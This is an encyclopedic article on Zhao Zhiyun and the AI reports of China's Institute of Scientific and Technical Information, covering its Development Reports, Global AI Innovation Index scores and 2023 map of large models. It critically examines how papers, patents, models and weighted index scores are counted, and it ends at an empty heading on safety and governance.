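# Zhao Zhiyun and China's state-backed reports on AI development and governance

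## Zhao Zhiyun and the institute behind the reports

Zhao Zhiyun (赵志耘) is a Chinese economist who headed the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC, 中国科学技术信息研究所) while it published a series of reports on artificial intelligence. ISTIC is a research and information body under China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Zhao presented several of the reports in public. The main ones are the China New Generation AI Development Reports, which began in May 2019; the Global AI Innovation Index, which scores countries; and the China AI Large Model Map of May 2023, which surveys Chinese AI models with at least a billion parameters.

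The reports present a view of AI from inside the science ministry's information service, but they do not set policy. They show what the ministry's analysts think is worth counting and where those analysts believe China leads or lags.

### Zhao's posts

Zhao held three posts in the spring of 2021. Wuhan University's *A Reflection on the Scientific and Technological Information Work* (2021), an account of a seminar she gave on 29 May that year, lists her as Communist Party secretary of ISTIC, director of ISTIC, and director of MOST's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Research Center (the Research Center), which works on AI policy. In a Chinese public institute, the Party secretary leads the Party organisation and the director runs the administration, and different people often hold the two jobs. Her professional rank was "researcher" (研究员), the top grade for research staff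 and roughly equivalent to a full professor.

Wuhan University's *Pingwen Zhang Met with Zhiyun Zhao's Team* (2023) records that she still held both ISTIC posts on 20 March 2023, when she led a delegation to meet the university's president. The Model Map came out two months later.

At least one of the two posts has since changed hands. Huang Qi (黄琦) was ISTIC's Party secretary by July 2026, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘垠 [Liu Yin], 2026), an article in MOST's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, on the launch of that year's Innovation Index. The article gives Huang no other title, so the director could be Huang, Zhao or someone else. *Yao Changqing*, an undated profile from STM, an international association of scientific publishers, names Yao as a deputy director.

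### What ISTIC does

The institute began in 1956 as an information institute within the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By late 1957 its staff were studying how to match foreign scientific and technical information to China's needs, and in 1958 it became a national institute. China was poor and had few laboratories, so the institute was meant to save the country's engineers years of work by showing them what others had already published.

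ISTIC still collects and supplies literature as part of its work. It is a partner in the National Science and Technology Library, a network meant to give researchers shared access to scientific publications. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the network in 2000.

A second line of work grew out of counting that literature. A citation database records which earlier papers each paper cites. Analysts can count citations to a journal, scientist or institution, and officials can use the totals to judge performance. These totals depend on which journals the database covers. In 2000 China had about 925,000 full-time-equivalent research staff, more than any country except the United States and Russia, yet its share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, an American database, had never passed 5%. A Chinese scientist who published in a Chinese journal could be nearly invisible in that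 index, so ISTIC built a domestic equivalent.

ISTIC's ambitions have since widened. At the 2026 Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference in Beijing, it presented the framework for a "world science citation database", which it developed with Zhejiang Lab, a research laboratory in Hangzhou. According to Huanqiu's *七十六种中国科技期刊跻身国际顶尖阵营* (2026), the project is meant to supply data for evaluating journals and to guide Chinese journals towards world-class standing.

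Like ISTIC, the China Association for Science and Technology, a national federation of scientific societies, evaluates journals. Huanqiu reports that the 2025 edition of the association's journal influence index put 76 Chinese journals in the top 5% of their fields worldwide, 9.5 times the number in the 2020 edition.

The AI reports belong to the third line of work, policy research, and use methods from the other two. The 2026 Innovation Index, which ISTIC compiled with Peking University, scores 46 countries on 41 indicators, several of which are counts of papers, patents and models. ISTIC is well placed to do this because it has counted publications across countries for decades. Judging whether such counts capture what matters about AI is harder, and experience with citation data is not enough to settle it.

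### The 2017 Plan and the Research Center

The phrase "new generation AI" in the names of the Research Center and the Development Reports comes from the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 (the 2017 Plan). The 2017 Plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the core AI industry's yearly output of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

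Apart from the industry targets, these goals are comparative. Checking whether China has kept pace with the leading countries requires measuring both, which is a large part of why a ministry would want international rankings. The 2017 Plan also placed the office for carrying it out inside MOST, called for yearly and mid-term assessments of progress, and encouraged think tanks to study major questions in AI. The Research Center closely fits that last request. In 2021 Zhao ran both the Research Center, which was the ministry's AI policy centre, and ISTIC, its information institute.

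A weakness of this arrangement is that ISTIC's analysts have a reason to find progress. ISTIC publishes the figures on how Chinese AI is doing, and it is under MOST, which has much of the responsibility for making the 2017 Plan work.

The reports also cover China's weaknesses. At the July 2026 launch, Li Xiuquan (李修全), who directs ISTIC's research centre for key technology fields, said that China still trailed the United States in fundamental innovation and high-performance computing, and that the gap in AI venture capital had widened. Liu reported these remarks in the ministry's own newspaper. They are evidence that the reports are not just advertisement, but weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because a science ministry that wants money for basic research and computing benefits from a finding that China is short of both.

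### Information or intelligence

Foreign analysts place ISTIC within a broad Chinese programme to obtain foreign technology. The main account is *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington. Hannas and Chang write that China has run the programme since shortly after 1949, aiming to "leap past" basic research. The channels they list include students abroad, invited foreign experts, technology outreach offices within ministries, and a "world-class scientific literature monitoring system" that works around the clock.

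A later study, *China's STI Operations* (2021), covers only that monitoring system. STI stands for science and technology intelligence. CSET dates the system's founding statutes to 1958, the year ISTIC became a national institute, and says the system supported China's development of nuclear weapons. It puts the workforce at about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. That figure covers separate but interlocking organisations at every level of government, so it is weak evidence of ISTIC's own size or conduct. In CSET's view, the biggest difference between the American and Chinese systems is that American agencies use public sources to support secret reporting, whereas Chinese analysts turn to them first.

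Part of the disagreement over what ISTIC is comes from translating the Chinese word *qingbao* (情报). CSET points out that it covers both "information" and "intelligence", and that Chinese officials do not naturally separate the two. The institute's name contained *qingbao* until 1992 and has since contained *xinxi* (信息), which means information and has no connotation of espionage. The English account of Zhao's 2021 seminar uses both "information work" and "intelligence work" within a few lines for what is plainly the same activity. ISTIC sounds like a library or a spy agency depending on which word a translator consistently uses.

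Chinese writers on the subject tend to describe these institutions as similar to libraries. Zheng Yanning's 2011 article *Chinese scientific and technical information institutions* describes bodies that collect, store, process and pass on information to support scientific, economic and social development.

Zhao described the work in more strategic terms. She told the Wuhan students that its purpose had always been to serve as "ears and eyes, top soldiers and staff officers". "Top soldiers" is probably a translation of 尖兵, the scouts who go ahead of a column. She called open-source work a strategic necessity. She said analysts identify key core technologies for the central government and advise it on strategic decisions. For ministries and local governments, they follow what the English text calls "neck bottle technology", such as chips. This is almost certainly 卡脖子, the usual Chinese term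 for technologies with which a foreign supplier could choke China's industry. Analysts also give early warning of disruptive technologies. Zhao said companies need such services even more than government departments do, and want information on policies, industries and markets as well as technology.

Zhao and CSET largely agree about tracking. An institute that watches for foreign chokepoints and gives early warning of new technologies is monitoring foreign science, and Zhao presented this as its proper work. CSET goes further when it says that China "tracks—and transfers" foreign science and technology. Transfer can mean anything from reading a published paper to stealing a design, and the work Zhao described in Wuhan is at the open end of that range. Hannas makes a similar distinction in CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*, where he calls the gathering of open-source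 material "arguably the most benign aspect" of the Chinese effort.

The purpose of the CSET study also matters in weighing it. The study recommends that the United States set up its own National S&T Analysis Center, and cites China's success as proof that such a system can work. Making that case gives some reason to stress how large and capable the Chinese system is. It also means that the study does not treat monitoring foreign science as improper in itself.

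Zhao wanted ISTIC to grow into a think tank that provides "solutions for strategic decision-making at all levels". Officials who need early warning about chips do not wait for a report to be launched at a conference, so the published AI reports are probably only the part of the institute's advice that it was content for foreigners to read.

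## The New Generation AI Development Reports from 2019 onward

The Research Center, which MOST had set up the year before, released the first Development Report on 24 May 2019 at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai. MOST founded this annual conference in 2008 with the Shanghai government, Tongji University and others. According to Tongji University's *2019 Pujiang Innovation Forum Successfully Held in Shanghai* (2019), the forum formally opened on 25 May, when the science minister and Shanghai's mayor launched a national pilot area for AI in the city.

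### The 2019 edition

Xing (2019), in *Experts say more work needed on AI*, covered the launch for China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. Xing quotes Li Xiuquan, then deputy director of the Research Center, on the findings. Li also spoke about China's weaknesses at ISTIC's 2026 launch. Xing does not quote Zhao, so Li's explanations are not evidence of what Zhao thought in 2019.

The compilers compared countries on research, business and government policy, and they surveyed AI education within China.

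| Indicator | Finding in the 2019 edition |
|---|---|
| Papers, 2013–2018 | World total above 300,000; China about 74,000; United States about 52,000 |
| Citation impact | United States first |
| Patents | United States first |
| Companies and investment funds | United States ahead in scale |
| Ties between universities and industry | Israel and the United States ahead; China weak |
| Policy | 12 countries announced national AI strategies in 2018; 11 more were drafting one |
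| Talent | More than 30 Chinese universities had AI schools; 75 had AI majors or interdisciplinary majors; 40 high schools were piloting AI lessons |

Xing reports a Chinese lead over the United States only in papers, with just under a quarter of the world total against about a sixth. Papers are also the only measure for which Xing gives figures for both countries. For patents, companies and funds, Xing reports that the United States led but not by how much.

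Li called China and the United States the "two main pillars" of the world's AI research network and said the link between them was its strongest. Four months earlier, Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* (2019) had reported that Chinese researchers took relatively little part in international cooperation. Maria de Kleijn of Elsevier, a scientific publisher, blamed their isolation partly on the language barrier. Both accounts can be right, since the two largest producers write so many papers that they will share many of them even if a large part of China's output has no foreign author.

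### Universities and industry

China published more AI papers than any other country, but the main problem the report identified was that most came from universities and research institutes, which worked too little with companies. Li told Xing that AI research was "largely limited within universities", and that as a result few findings were used in commercial products. Zhao discussed the same problem in 2023.

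Figures from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, partly support this. A Chinese digest of the 2021 AI Index breaks down peer-reviewed AI papers by type of institution. Universities came first in all the main countries and regions. Company research institutes came second in the United States, with 19.2% of the country's papers, while government institutes came second in China, with 15.6%, and in the European Union, with 17.2%. Companies wrote a larger share of papers in the United States than in China, but China's pattern was much like Europe's.

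Authorship is also only a rough guide to collaboration. A company can license a university's patent or hire the student who did the work, and neither appears in a list of authors. Wang Yingchun, who directed a Shanghai research centre on science and technology development, told Xing that teams from Shanghai universities were now often starting businesses in Suzhou and Zhejiang province. Xing gives no figure for the rate of transfer that would reconcile Li's general complaint with Wang's local examples. Wang was describing one of the richest and best-connected regions in China, so transfer could easily have been worse in the country as a whole.

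The compilers also found that China lacked basic theoretical research. Zhang and Wang (2019), writing that July for the Development Research Center, a think tank under the State Council, likewise listed too little investment in basic research among China's defects, along with a weak industrial base, poorly connected government data and weak training of personnel. The compilers' two complaints, that research was concentrated in universities and that it still lacked theory, could both be true if much of the output was papers that refined known methods. Such papers would have been too derivative to change the theory and too far from a product to interest a company.

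Incentives may explain some of this. Where officials judge institutions by publication and citation totals, researchers have more reason to write another paper than to spend two years helping a company apply their earlier work.

### What a count of papers measures

To count a country's AI papers, an analyst has to choose a database, decide which papers are about AI, and decide which country to credit when a paper's authors work in several. Each choice can change the total substantially. The Research Center found a little over 300,000 papers worldwide for the six years to 2018. *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, an analysis by the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle, reported more than 143,000 for 2018 alone.

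The date when China took the lead is just as uncertain. AI2 placed it in 2006. The AI Index, counting only journal papers, had China ahead briefly in 2004 and then again from 2017. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports on a white paper that implies a lead since 2018. China leads in all these counts by 2018, so its first place in the 2019 edition is not in much doubt, though the size of its lead is less certain.

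The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), run by CSET, counted 459,932 English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, or 25% of the world total, and 261,681 with at least one at an American organisation, or 14%. China's lead over the United States was about 1.4 to 1 in the Research Center's figures and is about 1.8 to 1 in ETO's. The two counts follow different rules, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to the trend. ETO also counts a paper by a Chinese and an American author once for each country, so many papers would be counted twice if the two countries cooperate as much as Li said.

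Citations are the usual way to adjust for quality, and the United States still leads on that measure, with 33.9 citations per article against 22.3 for China. This gap may overstate the difference in quality. China's yearly output grew by 119% over the period and America's by 35%, so the average Chinese article is newer and has had less time to collect citations. An average also falls when a country adds many minor papers, even if its best work is as good as before. Multiplying articles by citations per article gives China about 10.3 million citations and the United States about 8.9 million. On these figures, China leads in "influence" if the word refers to the whole body of work rather than the typical paper.

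A large number of papers is good evidence of a large research community and a supply of trained people, but poor evidence of who can build the most capable systems, because companies build most of the leading models and disclose less and less about them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 90% of notable models to industry and finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. A company can train such a model and add only one paper, or none, to its country's total. For that reason, the Research Center's warning about universities and industry has held up better than its headline figure.

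### The 2020 edition

The next edition came out on 22 October 2020, again at the Pujiang Innovation Forum, and had a wider group of compilers. Xinhua's *China's AI-related patent filings register double-digit growth* (2020) credits researchers from more than ten units but names only one, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, another think tank under MOST. The edition was therefore a product of the ministry's wider research system, and Xinhua's story does not link its findings to Zhao personally.

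Xinhua's figures cover one year, while the first edition covered six. China published 28,700 AI papers in 2019, up 12.4%, and received more than 30,000 AI patent filings, up 52.4%. The growth rates imply about 25,500 papers and a little under 20,000 filings in 2018, so filings overtook papers within a year. Chinese universities file many patents themselves, and a filing is only a request for protection, so this change does not by itself show that research moved closer to industry.

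The two editions may not have counted papers the same way. If China published 25,500 papers in 2018, as the calculation above implies, that year alone accounted for more than a third of the 74,000 in the first edition's six-year total. Output could have grown that fast, but a change of database or of the definition of AI would produce the same result.

One useful addition was a list of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers of the previous five years. Chinese researchers produced 21 of them, which put China second. That share was only slightly below China's share of all papers in the 2019 edition, which was just under a quarter. This is a better result than the 2019 edition's assessment of citation impact would suggest, though with only 100 papers on the list, a few could change the result noticeably.

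The edition also reported that three regions, around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the area linking Guangdong with Hong Kong and Macao, had 83% of China's AI companies. Synced's *New Report Number Shows AI Patent Applications in China Exceeded 30,000* (2020) adds that Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong were among the places that published the most, and that China's activity and influence at the top international AI conferences kept growing. In 2019, 180 universities gained approval to offer undergraduate AI programmes. Xinhua also mentions 11 universities with AI colleges or research institutes, presumably new ones, since the first edition had already found more than 30 AI schools.

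Xinhua's story does not compare national strategies or mention weak ties between universities and industry. This does not show that the report dropped either subject, because the story is only six short paragraphs long and Xinhua says that the report covered challenges as well as progress in carrying out China's AI plan. Covering that progress matches the yearly assessments that the 2017 Plan called for, and 2020 was the year of the Plan's first targets.

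The last known edition is from October 2020. Two editions in consecutive years suggest that the Research Center meant the report to be annual, but there is no basis for saying that it stayed annual or that the series still runs. A report with nearly the same name was released in Suzhou on 30 July 2026. *《新一代人工智能发展年度报告（2025-2026）》在苏州发布* (常, 2026) describes it as a study of the world AI industry that focuses on computing power, network capacity, storage and electricity, and also assesses how competitive different cities are. Because "new generation AI" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, the similar title is not enough to show that the Suzhou report is a third edition.

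### The similarly named Nankai series

The Development Report is more easily confused with the China New Generation AI Technology Industry Development Report (中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告), whose Chinese title differs by four characters, 科技产业 ("science and technology industry"). The Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies (CINGAI, 中国新一代人工智能发展战略研究院) publishes the latter. According to Xinhua's *China's academic ecology fuels AI industry* (2019), the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Tianjin city government set up CINGAI in 2017. Its chief economist, Liu Gang, also headed the Institute of Economics at Nankai University in Tianjin. CINGAI released its 2019 report in Tianjin on 18 May, six days before the Research Center's launch in Shanghai.

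CINGAI counted 745 Chinese AI companies as of the end of February 2019. According to an article by Liu that Huanqiu carried, this was 21.67% of the world total of 3,438, behind the United States with 1,446 companies, or 42.06%. CINGAI's figure does not show how many Chinese AI companies ISTIC counted.

Mixing the two reports also produces contradictions. Liu wrote that China had more AI patents than any other country, while the Research Center put the United States first. The most likely explanation is that they counted different things, since counting all applications tends to favour China and counting patents that also seek protection abroad tends to favour the United States. Liu and Li also judged the role of universities differently. Liu told Xinhua that application-oriented academic research had played a big role in helping AI companies develop, while Li complained the same week that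 little university research reached the market.

One figure also changes meaning in translation. Xinhua's English story reports that 94 universities published 19,374 AI papers in 2018, more than the United States. Liu's Chinese article gives 19,374 as the number of domestic papers only (国内论文), lists 45,913 international papers separately, and makes no comparison with American output. The Chinese version is safer to use.

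CINGAI's series outlasted the Research Center's. Huanqiu reported 797 companies in the 2020 edition, which described them as "backbone" firms, and 中国新一代人工智能发展战略研究院's *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告（2024）* (2024) drew on 4,311. Much of that increase probably comes from broader coverage. Tong (2026) reports in *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another state research body, counted 6,003 Chinese companies and 13,725 American ones in September 2025. Compared with CINGAI's 745, the Chinese figure looks like an eightfold rise in six and a half years, but China's share of the world total is lower in the newer count, at about 16%.

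## The Global AI Innovation Index and the 2023 map of Chinese large models

The Global AI Innovation Index combines measures of research, talent, computing, business and investment into one score for each country.

According to Liu Yin, Huang Qi said at the July 2026 launch that ISTIC and Peking University had run the study for seven years and had presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the last six. The first edition therefore dates from 2020. China apparently came third in it, since China Daily's *World's top 10 countries in AI innovation* (2021) describes China's second place in the next edition as a rise from third. China has held second place since then, and the United States has come first in every edition.

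The years in the titles can mislead anyone comparing editions. The early editions took their names from the year they assessed, so the 2023 edition came out in July 2024. The next one assessed 2024 but had 2025 in its title, so no edition at the conference had 2024 in its title.

The 2020 edition had four dimensions: infrastructure, resources and environment, research and development, and industry and application. By the 2023 edition, ISTIC also assessed international cooperation, now the fifth dimension. The 2026 edition divides the five dimensions into 15 second-level and 41 third-level indicators. Press accounts of the launches give these numbers but not the weights, so readers cannot recalculate a score from them.

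### How weights affect a ranking

The Innovation Index is a composite index, a single score made by weighting and adding several separate measures. The compilers first choose the measures. They then convert them to a common scale, because papers and dollars cannot be added together. One common method gives the lowest country 0, the highest 100 and the rest a score in proportion:

score = 100 × (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)

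Finally, the compilers multiply each score by its weight and add the results. In the following invented example, countries A and B belong to a larger group, and their figures are already on the common scale.

| | Research | Industry | Total with equal weights | Total with research 30%, industry 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 62 |
| Country B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 70.5 |

Country A leads with equal weights and stays ahead as long as research has more than about 45% of the weight. If research has less, country B leads, even though neither country has changed.

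A country that leads on every measure ranks first under any weights. In the 2020 edition, according to Dahe.cn (2021), China came third in research and development, third in industry, fourth in infrastructure and eighth in resources and environment. It still came second overall because the countries that beat it in one dimension did worse in others. If resources and environment had carried most of the weight, China could easily have ranked lower. By 2026 China was second in all five dimensions, so the weights affect its overall rank much less, though they still affect the size of its gap with the United States.

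The choice of indicators also affects the rankings, because indicators that divide by population tend to favour small, rich countries, while those that count totals favour China and the United States. In the 2020 edition China had 17 top AI scholars for every million university students, while Luxembourg, which came first, had 567. Luxembourg has fewer than 10,000 university students, so its first place rests on about five scholars. China also had 290 AI workers per million workers, compared with Singapore's 7,133.

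Even the raw counts are less certain than a score with two decimal places suggests. Dahe.cn puts the number of Chinese AI papers for 2019 at 55,200, while the 2020 Development Report, from the same ministry's research system, gave 28,700. Both could be accurate under different definitions of an AI paper, but a definition that nearly doubles China's total can also change its score.

Outside checks would help ISTIC's index. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes a broader ranking of countries on innovation. Its *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) explains that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre carries out an independent statistical assessment of that ranking. Press accounts of ISTIC's index mention no similar assessment.

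### The scores since 2020

Shanghai Daily's *China close behind US in Global AI Innovation Index* (2021) gives the scores for the 2020 edition, and Liu Xiaojie's *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year* (2024) gives those for 2023. The 2025 scores come from Xinmin Evening News (2025), a Shanghai newspaper, and the 2026 scores from Liu Yin. For the 2021 and 2022 editions, Chinascope's *China's State Think Tank* and China Daily's *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in artificial intelligence* (2023) report the countries' standing without scores.

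| Edition | Released | United States | China | Gap in points | China's score as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | July 2021 | 66.31 | 50.6 | 15.7 | 76% |
| 2021 | September 2022 | first | second | – | – |
| 2022 | July 2023 | first | second | – | – |
| 2023 | July 2024 | 74.7 | 52.7 | 22.0 | 71% |
| 2025 | July 2025 | 77.97 | 58.01 | 19.96 | 74% |
| 2026 | July 2026 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 | 77% |

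ISTIC describes the gap between the Chinese and American scores as steadily narrowing. It did narrow by about two points a year in the last three editions, but it was smaller in the 2020 edition than in any of those three. China's score is about the same percentage of the American score as it was in 2020.

The gap may have grown in the early 2020s because the United States pulled ahead. According to Chinascope's summary of the 2021 edition, the gap was still closing then, so it would have widened in 2022 or 2023, when ChatGPT and its American rivals appeared. A change of method could also have widened it, and ISTIC added a dimension to the index at some point in those years. The scores alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right, so it is safer to measure the trend from the 2023 edition.

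In the latest edition, China gained 2.48 points and the United States 0.47. Liu Yin lists four indicators on which the gap between them shrank by more than ten points: data centres, AI patents granted per person, high-impact machine-learning models and open-source activity. If all 41 indicators counted equally, four ten-point changes would narrow the overall gap by about one point. Single indicators can also change sharply, as when Britain's score for AI venture capital rose by almost 35 points in a year, which a few very large deals might be enough to cause.

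China's lead over third place has changed more than its gap with first place. The lead grew from almost 15 points in the 2023 edition to about 21 in the 2025 edition, when Britain scored 36.6, then fell to 20.5 in 2026.

Zhao's remarks at the launches tended to be more cautious than the headlines. In 2023 she said that China had moved up in networks, talent, education and patents but still trailed the United States on most other indicators. She saw "huge room for improvement in innovative scale and quality". A year later Zhao, whom Liu Xiaojie identified as ISTIC's Party secretary, said that China should do better in original innovation and in developing and using data. She said the index was meant to give an objective picture of AI innovation and governance worldwide and to make China's position clear.

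### Computing, electricity and specialised models in 2026

In the 2026 edition, ISTIC also reported that spending on computing surged in 2025 and that the United States was far ahead in both the size and growth rate of its computing clusters. American projects received over 80% of the world's venture investment in computing infrastructure that year.

Electricity is one constraint on this growth. The compilers expect data centres' power use worldwide to grow by an average of 18% a year from 2023 to 2026, or about 64% in total. Data centres make up about 0.72% of China's installed generating capacity, a smaller share than in the United States, and ISTIC considers China's grid relatively able to take on more. Spare electricity would help China if power became scarcer than chips, but it helps less while advanced chips are still the tighter limit.

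The compilers also found the business moving from general-purpose models to models specialised for particular industries. In 2025, for the first time, specialised AI companies outnumbered general-purpose ones among unicorns (private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) and raised more money. Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) describes related shifts from training models to running them for users, and from single tools to redesigning whole business processes. Leading developers are therefore starting to sell companies services as well as access to a model.

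Huang made the bolder claim that leading Chinese models were on average 30.4% more efficient than American ones, measured as a model's score on an intelligence index divided by the computing used to train it. This ratio favours smaller training runs almost automatically, because scores usually rise much more slowly than computing. If one model scores 50 with one unit of computing and another scores 60 with ten units, the first has more than eight times the second's ratio despite being the weaker model. Chinese developers have had to economise on chips, and many have done so skilfully, but this measure does not distinguish skill from a smaller training run. Huang also said that leading Chinese models charge about a quarter of American prices for the same amount of text, a comparison that matters more to customers.

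His claim that Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads has better outside support. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of them between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new models adapted from an existing one were based on a Chinese model.

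### Foreign indexes

Other rankings agree with ISTIC on the order of the top countries. Stanford's AI Index team runs a similar tool, with weights set by a panel of experts. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) ranks the United States first by a wide margin for 2023, followed by China and Britain, the same top three as in ISTIC's ranking for that year.

The gap between first and second varies more. Tortoise Intelligence, a London research firm, gave the United States 100 and China 62.9 in its 2021 index, as the Chinese technology news site ijiwei reported. That gap of 37 points is more than twice the 15.7 in the ISTIC edition released the same year, partly because Tortoise set the leader's score at 100. Rescaling ISTIC's scores in the same way gives China about 76 and a gap of about 24. Tortoise's gap is still much wider, so the two compilers must have chosen or weighted their indicators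 differently. Describing China as "18 points behind" is therefore meaningful only within ISTIC's own index.

### The Model Map

ISTIC presented the Model Map at the Zhongguancun Forum in late May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISTIC defined large models as those with at least one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It found 79 in China and described the count as incomplete. Beijing had 38 and Guangdong 20, together 73% of the total.

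Zhao told the forum that Chinese research on large models was booming, with breakthroughs in several technical approaches at once. Language was the most active field, followed by multimodal models, which combine types of data such as text and images. There were few large models for computer vision or speech. She said that the United States and China had together released more than 80% of the world's large models, and that China had to narrow the gap with the United States. She called for better coordination of resources and faster basic research, and for China to take an active part in governance.

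Local governments were offering developers public computing power. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai had the most models and had also bought the most AI servers in the previous three years. A link is unsurprising because developers need servers, but these places are also rich and have many technology companies, so the pattern does not show that a poorer province could attract developers by buying servers.

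China Daily published Cheng's (2023) *China making headway in large-scale AI models* in English on 1 June and a bilingual version the next day. The English and Chinese texts are inconsistent in several places.

| Subject | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research by universities and companies | "declining" | "still insufficient" (仍不足) |
| Share of Chinese models that are open | half | more than half |
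| US and Chinese share of the world's models | 80% | over 80% |
| Provincial-level regions developing models | more than 14 | 14 |

The first difference matters most. "Declining" would lead a reader of the English to conclude that ties between Chinese universities and companies were weakening, whereas "still insufficient" means only that they were not strong enough, which fits what the Research Center had said about weak ties in 2019. The Chinese version is probably closer to Zhao's words. Much of it follows the English sentence by sentence, so a translator working only from the English would have written "declining" too. The differences suggest that someone checked the original report or Zhao's speech.

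The English version also calls the findings "a rare public statement" by the institute, a phrase that is not in the Chinese version. The description does not really fit, because the institute had already presented the Innovation Index at two public conferences.

Cheng explains "open source" as "freely available" but doesn't specify what a developer had to release to qualify. Meinhardt and colleagues distinguish models whose trained parameters anyone can download from the much rarer ones whose developers also publish the training data and code. The Model Map's "more than half" probably consists mostly of the first kind.

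Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, told Cheng that open models could not match foreign companies' private ones, and that relying on them would limit what Chinese companies could achieve. Lee was thinking largely of foreign open models, and many Chinese developers did begin by building on Llama, from the American company Meta. Chinese companies went further than Lee expected. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by December 2025, 22 Chinese open models ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, though they warn that developers can game such rankings.

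### What 79 models measure

A count of models above a size threshold measures how many organisations have the money, chips and staff to build large models. It is a much weaker measure of quality, because a barely useful model with one billion parameters adds as much to the total as the best model in the country.

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, published a month before the Model Map, show that a model's size can be a poor guide to its ability. They examine 26 Chinese models released from 2020 to 2022, chosen as the most significant, and treat parameter counts as only "a rough proxy for performance". Two of the 26 would have missed ISTIC's threshold. One of them, NÜWA, had 870 million parameters and achieved the best results then known on eight image and video tasks.

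At the other end of the scale, Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as Yuan 1.0, a model from the server maker Inspur. Yet Ding and Xiao's figures imply that Inspur used about 75 times as much computing to train Yuan 1.0 as Alibaba used for M6-10T. M6-10T has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters process any one piece of text, so a developer can add parameters without a proportional increase in computing.

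It can even be unclear what counts as one model. Foreign reports in 2021 described WuDao 2.0, from a Beijing research institute, as a single system with 1.75 trillion parameters. Ding and Xiao found that it was a family of models, including separate ones for language, images with text, and picture generation. An analyst could reasonably count it once or several times.

China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), published two years after the Model Map, gives a much larger total, which it takes from a Xinhua report on that year's World AI Conference. It puts the number of models released worldwide at 3,755, about 40% of them Chinese. The article credits the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology with figures on AI companies but does not say who counted the models.

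The figures 26, 79 and 1,509 are not comparable because they were compiled in different ways. Ding and Xiao picked a sample rather than trying to count every model. ISTIC tried to count every model above a stated size and knew that it had missed some. The 2025 article states no minimum size, so its total may include small models, and perhaps several versions of the same one. The number of Chinese models certainly grew a great deal between 2023 and 2025, but the rate cannot be calculated from these figures. Repeating ISTIC's count would be harder now because many leading developers keep their parameter numbers secret.

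### ISTIC's figures abroad

Media outside mainland China have mostly reported ISTIC's results without discussing the method. *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports the 2025 scores and China's shortfall in valuable patents and venture capital. Hạo Thiên's *Three new trends shape global AI development* relayed Xinhua's account of the 2026 edition to readers in Vietnam. Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* reprinted Cheng's English story, so the less accurate "half" spread more widely than the Chinese wording. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese news in English, went beyond its source with a headline describing China's AI technology as "Leading the World", although its own summary also places the United States in the top tier.

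Specialists seem to use the index less. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, profiles nine indexes, and ISTIC's is not one of them. Outside researchers may find it hard to rely on an index with unfamiliar weights, published by a ministry with a stake in the result. But they have few alternatives. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, says China discloses far less about its industry and technology than it used to. ITIF relied instead on company case studies and on experts, most of whom could speak anonymously. A yearly Chinese series in which ISTIC admits weaknesses is therefore worth reading, even for someone who distrusts the totals.

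According to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*, the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". But American private investment in AI reached about $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in resources because it leaves out public money. Ding and Xiao found that the Chinese government paid for much of the computing behind the country's early large models.

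Stanford's finding on performance is already out of date. By December 2026 the strongest public models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese open models were some months behind. ISTIC's own assessment in July was closer to this, with the United States ahead in programming, mathematical reasoning and agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and China strong in video generation. The Innovation Index can still show a gap of 18 points when the models are months apart, because it also counts investment and computing capacity, where the American lead is much larger than in the models themselves.

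## What Zhao and the reports say about safety, ethics and international governance

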